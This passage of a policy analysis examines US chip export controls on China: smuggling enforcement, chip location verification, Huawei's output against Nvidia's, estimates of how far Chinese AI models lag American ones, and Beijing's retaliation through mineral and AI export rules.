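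BIS can also fine companies without a trial. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending $126 million of chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted Chinese customer. The fine was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. Whether a fine of that size deters smugglers depends on how likely they are to be fined. If a dealer sells chips for one and a half times what they cost, the profit is half their value, so a fine of twice their value cancels it out on average only if the chance of being fined is at least 25 per cent. If the dealer doubles the price, the chance must be at least 50 per cent. Epoch AI's central guess is that only a quarter of smuggling is ever discovered, and a front company with no assets may never pay. Prison is therefore the more serious threat, at least for people the authorities can arrest.

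BIS has few people to find smuggled chips. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner have proposed the BIS STRENGTH Act, which would let BIS hire up to 25 specialists from outside the civil service for terms of up to five years, according to The Siasat Daily. That is a modest increase given that the smuggling trade is worth billions of dollars.

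Another bill in the same package would give the government ten years instead of five to bring a civil or criminal case over an export violation. Its sponsors say that Chinese smuggling operations often take longer than five years to uncover and prosecute. Under the present limit, the government would have until 2028 to prosecute any illegal shipment Megaspeed may have made in 2023. Congress made the same change for sanctions violations in 2024. However, honest exporters would have to worry about old transactions for twice as long and would probably have to keep records longer. The extra time would also not speed up investigations, and a smuggled chip may be obsolete before the case reaches court.

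### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A faster way to detect smuggling would be to have chips report their location. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location within six months of the bill becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with.

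One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the answer takes. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds and signals travel at most *v* kilometres per millisecond, the distance *d* to the chip cannot exceed:

d = v × t / 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in a vacuum. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's response within ten milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, even at the vacuum speed. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the response, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the response arrive sooner.

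Such a check would have helped in the cases above, because a dummy server with a genuine label cannot sign anything, and Megaspeed could have shown where its 50,000 uncatalogued chips were. But a smuggler can keep chips off the internet. Some honest operators do the same for security, so a missing response would justify an inspection but would not prove a crime. A skilled attacker might also extract the secret key and answer from another machine. The checks would not address renting either, because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia that stays where it is supposed to be.

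Nvidia objects that building outside control into chips would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. The concern about trust is real. In July 2025, two months after Cotton introduced the bill, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, and Nvidia denied that there were any. The concern about hackers is a stronger argument against a remote off switch, which the bill does not require, than against a check that only measures how long a chip takes to respond. In December 2025, it emerged that Nvidia had built software that lets customers track the location of their chips, which weakened its case. However, the software is optional, and smugglers would not install it.

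## How much the controls have slowed Chinese AI

Smuggling and renting have given Chinese companies a good deal of the computing power that the export rules aimed to deny them. It is impossible to know how much the rules still slowed them without seeing how they would have done with free access to chips. The available measurements seem to conflict. Chinese AI chips are far behind American ones and falling further behind, yet Chinese models have mostly stayed within a year of the best American models, and sometimes within a few months.

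### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

In 2025 Nvidia and Huawei both published plans for the chips they expected to sell over the following years. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that December, compares the two companies' chips by TPP, the processing score in the export rules. Nvidia's best chip was then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and McGuire expects it to be 17 times as powerful in the second half of 2027. The Ascend 950 chips that Huawei scheduled for 2026 have a lower TPP than the Ascend 910C it was already selling.

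McGuire says the controls on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC at the 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia last used for an AI chip in 2020. He also suspects SMIC made few of the earlier Ascend chips. TSMC illicitly produced nearly three million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so some of Huawei's apparent progress may have depended on manufacturing in Taiwan.

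The five-to-one ratio compares the TPP of Nvidia's B300, about 60,000, with the 910C's, about 12,000. But the B300 reaches that score only with 4-bit numbers, which developers use mostly to run finished models. At 16 bits its TPP is about 36,000, or three times the 910C's. On the other hand, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C delivers only 60 per cent of an H100's performance, although its TPP is about three-quarters of the H100's. Adjusting for both differences makes the ratio about four to one.

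Huawei has not caught up since. Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, told a Senate committee in June that the ratio was between five and eight (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026). Feith added that Huawei's Ascend 950PR had been on sale for three months and still trailed Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

### Huawei's total output

Huawei admits that its chips are weaker and plans to make up for this by using more of them. Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia considers chip controls futile because China can use its other advantages to combine large numbers of chips. This approach depends on how many chips Huawei can make, so McGuire calculates its total output in two scenarios. The table shows the scenario more favourable to Huawei.

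| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei chips (high case) | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The 4 and 2 per cent figures are close to an upper limit, though people often quote them as a forecast, as Anthropic does. In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes half as many chips, so its share is half as large and falls to 1 per cent in 2027.

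The calculation leaves out other chip designers, but including them would not narrow the gap. McGuire estimates that Google's chips would add about a third to Nvidia's total, while those of Cambricon, another Chinese designer, would add about an eighth to Huawei's. He also assumes that Nvidia's output grows by only 50 per cent a year, after doubling in 2025. However, one of his comparisons exaggerates the gap, because it sets about 600 of Huawei's planned "SuperPods" against almost 300,000 of Nvidia's racks, when a SuperPod contains 8,192 chips and a rack contains 72.

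The main uncertainty is how many chips Huawei makes now. Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to 800,000, and a shortage of memory may explain much of the spread. McGuire reports SemiAnalysis' estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies that year but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. Each 910C contains two dies, so 1.5 million dies is enough for 750,000 chips. If SemiAnalysis is right, the December 2024 memory control cut Huawei's possible 2025 output by well over half, a clearer effect than most other controls have had.

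Newer figures also put Huawei's AI chip production at a low single-digit percentage of US production. Feith cites an Institute for Progress forecast that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or roughly 235,000 to 600,000 H100s. The forecast for the United States is 6.89 million B300 equivalents, so Huawei would produce about 1 to 2 per cent as much. Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a partisan commentary that presents the increase as proof that the controls backfired. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to October. At that rate, Huawei's annual AI chip revenue would be 2.6 per cent of Nvidia's annual revenue.

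Huawei's chip revenue is expected to grow by 60 per cent, while McGuire's median case has its chip output rising by 150 per cent in 2026. Either Huawei's average price has fallen a lot or its production is below McGuire's median case.

### The gap between models before Kimi K3

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, whereas they would be years behind if chips alone decided the matter. Epoch measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Leading models that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released between July and December 2025 all scored between 144.6 and 145.3, while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. OpenAI's o3 had passed 145 in April, so Alibaba was only three or four months behind in July, but by December these Chinese models were about eight months behind.

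The gap then narrowed again. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This comparison is slightly different, because some Chinese models are closed and some open ones are not Chinese. Four months was also a large difference in capability at that point, averaging eight points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

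CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found a wider gap. In April it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by eight months. In July CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyberattack skills alone, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.

### Kimi K3 and the autumn of 2026

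Kimi K3 appeared to eliminate most of this lead in July. RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) reports that it ranked third on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, slightly behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and first on Arena's ranking for code. K3 came out 49 days after Claude Opus 4.8, which it beat on several rankings, and 37 days after Fable 5, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China "has caught up in frontier AI".

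K3 did worse in tests of hacking ability. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also had models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases and K3 in none. K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which would have been hard to predict a month earlier from the 11-step average of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model.

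These tests cover only one skill, and the institutes gave no overall lag in months. Moonshot may have cared less about hacking than about coding. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to popular benchmarks at the expense of other abilities. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose models compete with K3. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, a source with less at stake, reaches a similar view and notes that K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If that score holds up, K3 was a big model that arrived about when the trend predicted, and the lag did not shrink sharply.

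Estimates from the autumn still disagree. The browser maker Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, puts the gap between open and closed models at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag at six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | Models compared | Lag in months |
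| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American | 7 (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | 8 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the nearest American model | 6 (cyber only: 4) |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed, by length of task | 4.4 |
| Barry, November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, cyber only | 6–7 |

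Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months, but treats Barry's cyber figure as if it covered AI in general.

CAISI's position has also become less secure. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary in August that the administration had removed one CAISI head after four days, that another had resigned after three months, and that the centre had reportedly been blocked from publishing assessments. An evaluator is less useful if it may publish only some of its results, even if it reports those honestly.

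### Why the estimates disagree

Some tests are too easy to show a difference between Chinese and American models. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96 or 97 per cent of the problems on three mathematics tests, and GPT-5.5 solved between 96 and 100 per cent. On unpublished tests, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 at translating software between programming languages, and 46 per cent to 79 on reasoning puzzles. An average that gives much weight to the easy tests will make the two countries look nearly equal.

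Gaps stated in per cent can mislead. Stanford University's AI Index put the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent, down from 15 earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The 3 per cent figure compares a DeepSeek score of 81.1 on the LiveBench test with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. On CAISI's scale, where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

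Using the same tests for years does not work either. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that every benchmark is tied to a particular period. Old tests become too easy for everyone, so followers appear to catch up even if the leaders have moved on to work that the tests do not cover.

Estimates of growth rates are even less reliable. Mozilla calculates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If that continued, open models would catch up in about a year. But scaling01 estimates that for AI in general, the length of software tasks doubles about every four months. If closed models improve at that rate, open models will hardly gain on them.

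Chinese models compare better on price than on capability scores. K3 cost 40 per cent less than Opus 4.8, according to Axios, and Mozilla found open models within a few points of the leaders at 30 to 60 per cent of the price. For a company that needs only a good model, the gap may already have closed. But a low price can reflect thin margins as well as good engineering, and the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst thinks a price war could keep the Chinese industry unprofitable until 2030. In CAISI's cost comparison, V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, depending on the test.

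For military purposes, the American lead is probably longer than public rankings suggest, because the rankings leave out unreleased models and what a government can do with AI depends on the best model it can get. RANE notes that the rankings on which K3 did so well omitted Anthropic's Mythos because the public could not use it. Anthropic had given an early version to selected partners in April, three months before K3. Chinese labs may also hold models back, but they have less computing power to spare for models they do not sell.

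The most reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that released Chinese models lag American ones by four to eight months. K3 was probably closer to four months behind in coding and closer to eight in hacking.

### From a chip deficit to a delay

A simple model shows what lag the chip figures would lead one to expect. Suppose that the compute used for frontier training grows *g*-fold a year, and that China has 1/*k* of the American amount. China then has today what the United States had *T* years ago, where *g* multiplied by itself *T* times equals *k*. Solving for *T* gives:

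T = ln k / ln g

Epoch AI currently estimates that compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold deficit means a delay of 2.30 / 1.61 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. McGuire uses 4.2-fold annual growth, the average since 2018, which gives 19 months. Faster growth shortens the delay because the follower reaches each level of compute sooner after the leader.

The observed lag is much shorter than 17 months, partly because the formula assumes that only compute improves. A Chinese lab with the American compute of 2025 does not have to use the methods of 2025. If better methods multiply the value of each chip *a*-fold a year, and reach both countries at the same time, the delay becomes:

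T = ln k / ln (g × a)

Nobody knows *a* well. Dario Amodei guessed 4 in 2025, and his team had earlier measured it at 1.68. For *k*, the United States has about 14.4 million H100 equivalents if it holds 72 per cent of the roughly 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025. The next table compares this with estimates of China's stock at the end of 2025, with *g* set to 5.

| Chips China can use | H100 equivalents | US advantage (k) | Delay from compute alone | Delay if a = 1.68 | Delay if a = 4 |
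| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports and Chinese-made | 1.2 million | 12.0 | 19 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| The same plus smuggled | 1.86 million | 7.7 | 15 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| The same plus rented abroad | 2.53 million | 5.7 | 13 months | 10 months | 7 months |

The last figure equals Epoch AI's seven-month average, but the exact match is luck, since several of the inputs are rough guesses and no single lab has all of a country's chips. The table does show that a country can have far fewer chips and still be only a short time behind, so K3's good scores alone do not prove that the controls failed. It also suggests that smuggling and renting chips together shortened the delay by three to six months. The licensed H200s that arrived in 2026 were too few to change much.

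Distillation can shorten the lag further, and so can Chinese engineering if a lab finds methods its American rivals lack. A lag of four months could result from either, so the table cannot be used to separate their effects.

Individual models also vary too much for the formula to predict any one of them. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. xAI used perhaps 120 times as many for Grok 4, yet Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch AI's index and K2 Thinking scored 145, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5 scored 150 with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute. The estimates for the two American models are speculative, but even if they are far off, the results suggest that the model trained with the most compute does not always score highest.

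One explanation is that most compute no longer goes to the final training run. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training, which gives a model its general knowledge, fell from 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent in late 2026, while post-training, which teaches it to reason and carry out tasks, rose from 5 to 55 per cent. If this is right, a lab's total number of chips matters more than the size of any one run. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, considers advanced chips and memory the main constraint on China, ahead of talent, data or electricity.

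### What Chinese developers say

Chinese AI companies say much the same. McGuire reports that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. Feith reports similar statements from leaders at Alibaba and Tencent. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that supplying American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's own chip industry.

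Companies don't usually advertise their weaknesses, which makes these statements more credible. But executives can also use a chip shortage to excuse a disappointing model, and complaining about it may persuade Beijing to let in more H200s. Chinese officials and state media have an incentive to play down the controls' effect, and Anthropic notes that they are the main voices in China calling the controls futile. American witnesses aren't neutral either. Nvidia wants to sell chips, Anthropic wants its rivals to have fewer, and McGuire and Feith both served on the National Security Council, which helped make the policy they defend.

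The prices companies pay are better evidence than their statements. Chinese buyers have paid up to twice the normal price for smuggled chips, which they would not do if Huawei could supply something as good. Feith takes the smuggling as a sign that the policy is "biting". It does show that chips are scarce, but each smuggled chip also slightly reduces the scarcity.

Evidence about particular models first appeared in November 2026. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. An unnamed source blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, and said the new rule on renting chips could push the release into 2027. The rule probably does not explain the missed date itself, because it was only about a week old and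 some data centres already serving Chinese companies had until 17 February to obtain the licence they needed to continue.

Moonshot has more to lose from the rule because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign providers. Another unnamed source said that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all access to compute abroad. The source added that data centres in China could not make up the shortfall. In that case, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027.

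A company's latest flagship model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. If Moonshot went from six to 12 months between releases, its average lag would therefore grow by about three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller if other Chinese labs released models in between.

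In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, expects American defences against distillation to hurt sooner than limits on renting computing power abroad, because the defences affect post-training and smaller updates, while the rental limits would affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend most on data centres abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on training systems. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

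### China without the controls

American labs had more money and an earlier start, so China would lag somewhat even if Washington had never restricted chips. The evidence above doesn't show how large that lag would be.

A rough guess can start from McGuire's figure that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese companies had kept buying at that rate, taking 22.5 per cent of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, they would have 4.5 million. If total supply had stayed the same and every other country had given up the same proportion of its chips, the United States would have about 12.3 million, an advantage of 2.7 to 1. The formulas then give a delay of four to eight months, compared with seven to 13 in the last row of the table. On these assumptions, the controls had added three to six months by the end of 2025.

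That would be a modest effect, but the estimate could easily be too high or too low. First, Chinese companies might not have paid for so many chips. American cloud companies spend seven times as much on data centres as their Chinese competitors. McGuire thinks the main reason is that the Chinese companies cannot get chips to put in them. Anthropic says that Chinese labs also lack revenue and capital. If money was the limit, the controls made less difference than estimated.

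The calculation also leaves out what Huawei might have done without the controls. In 2019 it was already selling a 7-nanometre AI chip made by TSMC. With continued access to TSMC's newest processes and Korean memory, Huawei might by now be a serious competitor to Nvidia, in China and elsewhere. If so, the controls on manufacturing slowed China more than the limits on finished chips did, and the estimate of three to six months is too low.

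The chip shortage may also have made Chinese engineers more inventive in some cases, such as DeepSeek's work on slow chip connections. Anthropic replies that finding better methods takes experiments, which also need chips, so a lab with more compute should discover more. This seems right on average, and it fits Chinese researchers' complaints better than the idea that the shortage has helped them.

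The effect should be larger after 2025, as the H800s that Chinese companies bought legally grow old. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have 11 times China's compute if Washington closed the remaining gaps. At that ratio, the formulas predict a delay of ten to 18 months, so Anthropic's claim that such measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months is plausible at the lower end. A 24-month lead would require a larger chip advantage than the one Anthropic cites, or substantial help from the defences against distillation.

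### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Many critics accept that the controls hurt Chinese AI labs at first but expect them to backfire later. *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that Washington is hastening China's rise. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) expects China to develop its own chips more effectively without access to American ones. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's "whole-of-nation" effort to become independent of Western chip technology, and sees Huawei's experience since 2019 as evidence that controls will not stop Chinese innovation in the long run.

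Feith and Anthropic answer that Beijing launched its main programmes to build a domestic chip industry years before the controls. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones, although the United States never imposed comparable controls on those industries. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that selling China chips would make Beijing give up on making its own. But the examples are less reassuring about the future, because China started behind in all four industries.

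Both sides have some evidence, one about demand for Chinese chips and the other about China's ability to make them. The controls almost certainly increased demand. Huawei's sales are rising by 60 per cent a year, and DeepSeek and Z.ai are spending engineers' time on making Ascend chips work, which they had little reason to do while they could buy Nvidia's best. There is much less evidence that the controls improved what Chinese factories can make. Seven years after its first 7-nanometre AI chip, Huawei still depends on a 7-nanometre process, and its output is shrinking as a share of Nvidia's. So far China has gained independence, but its chips are worse and it has too few of them.

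That could change if the extra money eventually buys better factories, which is why controls on chipmaking equipment matter so much. The two camps are closer on these controls than they sound. ITIF opposes broad bans on chips but praises the agreement with Japan and the Netherlands to withhold advanced machines, which it considers a far more effective way to slow China. Feith thinks equipment "may be the most important export-control issue of all" and complains that Japanese and Dutch firms still sell China too much of it. A government that followed only the advice they share would focus mostly on machines, parts and servicing.

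The next strong evidence should come from Huawei's Ascend 960, planned for the last quarter of 2027. It would be the first Huawei chip to surpass the H200, which Nvidia began selling in 2024. Production in large numbers would make the critics' prediction look much stronger than it did in 2026, while a delay or small output would mean that money and demand had not made up for the missing chipmaking machines.

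## How China and other states have responded

China has no better chips to withhold from the United States, so it has answered American export controls by restricting raw materials. In December 2024, the month Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing largely stopped licensing exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use all three. In April 2025, China responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and related magnets. Rare earths are metals used in electric motors, drones and guided missiles, and China refines most of the world's supply.

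### Rare earths and the rule on subsidiaries

The biggest clash began on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued its Affiliates Rule. Until then, a blacklisted company could often keep buying American technology through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed by name. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains that the rule extended the licence requirements to any foreign company in which blacklisted parties together own 50 per cent or more. The company faces the strictest requirements that apply to any of those owners. If one blacklisted company held 30 per cent of a chip designer and another held 20 per cent, the designer would face the stricter of the two owners' requirements, even if they were the smaller owner's.

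On 9 October China announced far wider controls on rare earths and new controls on battery equipment and industrial diamonds. Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and Beijing paused its October controls for the same period. The United States also cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent in return for Chinese help against fentanyl, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025). China kept its April controls, according to The Telegraph India's *Trump and Xi announce pause on rare earth controls*.

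On technology and minerals, the truce left Washington roughly where it had been before it issued the rule, because it gave up the new restriction to stop the retaliation that the restriction had provoked. Beijing learned that the threat worked. The two governments have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) stresses that BIS has suspended the rule without repealing it.

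### What further tightening costs

Chip controls take years to work because China keeps the chips it already has, while a shortage of magnets can stop a factory within weeks. In a confrontation, the United States therefore suffers first, even if China would lose more in the long run.

NDTV reported in September 2026 that this was the main limit on American policy. The administration had held back from sanctioning Chinese distillers and from cracking down on smuggling through Southeast Asia. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that the American AI boom also depends on many data-centre components from China. The Commerce Department added nothing to the Entity List for a year from October 2025, which fits this account.

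The rule of 16 November 2026 on smuggled and rented chips then tested how much more Beijing would tolerate. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. Beijing could easily retaliate by letting its year-old suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony lapse as scheduled on 27 November.

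China threatened countermeasures but kept its restrictions on mineral exports to the United States suspended. About a week after the rule came out, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to UA.News' *China extends suspension of export restrictions for the US until January 27* (2026). So the United States can sometimes tighten controls without losing its supply of minerals. China's response may have been mild partly because Washington described the rule as closing loopholes in existing policy. The extension was also for only two months, whereas the previous suspension had lasted a year, so Beijing can reconsider before 17 February, when existing data centres will need licences to keep serving large Chinese customers.

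A stronger measure would probably provoke a stronger response from China. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit, quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, expects it to be "a pretty big red line". Critics and supporters of chip controls come closest to agreeing on equipment restrictions, so the measure with the broadest support in Washington may also be the one most likely to lead China to reimpose its rare-earth controls.

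Each time Beijing restricts minerals, it weakens its own leverage by giving other countries a reason to build their own mines and refineries. Washington's critics have raised a similar problem in the debate about Huawei. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that Trump met the leaders of India, Australia and Japan in November and promoted deals to reduce dependence on any single foreign supplier. Mines and refineries take years to build, so China's leverage will last for some time.

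### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia

China also restricts the chips that Washington is willing to sell. It effectively blocked the H20 from about August 2025, while state media called the chip unsafe and outdated. The government barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips. In January 2026, the week BIS formally opened the way to H200 sales, Chinese officials told customs agents to keep the chip out and told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. The Business Times' *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted* reports that Chinese companies had by then ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total.

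The state planning agency later let in small batches of H200s. CNA cites a July report that total approvals could stay below 200,000 chips, less than a tenth of what the companies had ordered. Officials wanted companies to train models on the H200s and to use Chinese chips for inference where possible. Tom's Hardware argues that Beijing chose the quantities deliberately, because a batch of 10,000 is enough for serious training but too small to take the inference market from Chinese chipmakers.

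Chinese companies pay heavily for this policy. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, four times the list price, though the figure includes the rest of the server. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would add about a third to the estimated 1.86 million H100 equivalents that China had inside the country at the end of 2025.

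Beijing's motives are less clear, but it seems mainly to want to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group argued in Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips* that Beijing was seeking larger concessions on technology controls before Trump's visit in the spring. If bargaining had been the main motive, Beijing would probably have relaxed the limits after one of the three summits that followed, but it was still withholding approval for large imports in November. Beijing's apparent wariness of dependence undermines the American argument that selling older chips keeps China reliant on Nvidia.

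### Huawei at home and abroad

The limits on Nvidia give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. The research firm TrendForce, cited by Tom's Hardware, expects domestic chips to take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chip sales in 2026, up from the roughly 50 per cent it had forecast the previous December. The brokerage Bernstein projects that Nvidia's share will fall to 8 per cent, from 66 per cent in 2024. These figures show how well Beijing has kept Nvidia out, but they are poor evidence that Huawei's chips have become competitive, because buyers had little choice.

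Beijing has also spent heavily on chip factories. Just Security's *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration* cites the historian Chris Miller's estimate that since 2014 China has invested the equivalent of the American CHIPS Act almost every year. That act provided about $52.7 billion, so eleven years at that rate would come to about $580 billion. Investors expect new American controls to bring these factories more business. The day after the November rule, shares in SMIC rose as much as 9 per cent, while those of Chinese AI developers fell.

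Huawei is also looking for customers in other countries. It has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, which alarmed Washington and set off a rush to make a counteroffer, according to NDTV. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, at a Shanghai conference in July. Any chips sent to Egypt would be unavailable to Chinese labs, which already cannot get all the Huawei chips they want. For now these offers matter more as diplomacy than as a rival supply of computing power. A few modest projects would be enough to show other governments, especially those that dislike Washington's conditions, that they have an alternative.

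### A Chinese law on AI theft, and controls on weights

In July 2026 China was considering its own punishments for AI theft. At meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies, officials discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* attributes the discussion of punishments to a single source and says it was unclear when or whether the measures would take effect.

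Such a law would probably work best against employees in China who pass unpublished weights or chip designs to foreigners, because Chinese police can arrest them. It would do little against a thief in California, just as American law does little against a thief in China. If the law defines "leak" broadly, it could frighten researchers out of ordinary conversations with foreign colleagues. It is unknown whether the law would cover distillation.

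Concern about data leaks may lead Beijing to act against some distillation. Merchants on Chinese shopping sites sell access to Claude through relay services, and NDTV reports that Chinese regulators are worried about data leaking through them. If regulators closed these services, they would also remove one of the disguised routes for distillation that American labs complain about.

On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft that would restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, including the weights and source code of the most powerful models. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) lists three technical thresholds: 10²⁶ operations of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant rankings. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key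 tech* (2026) says the rule would apply only to models trained on "important data", which would make it narrower.

The Chinese draft's compute threshold matches that of 4E091, the American control on closed weights, which BIS rescinded the day after China's comment period closed. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the draft's size limit. But the draft does not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and it provides for automatic licences for some open-source exports. Foreigners could also still use Chinese models through apps and APIs. How much the draft would restrict future open-weight releases depends on how officials apply the automatic licences.

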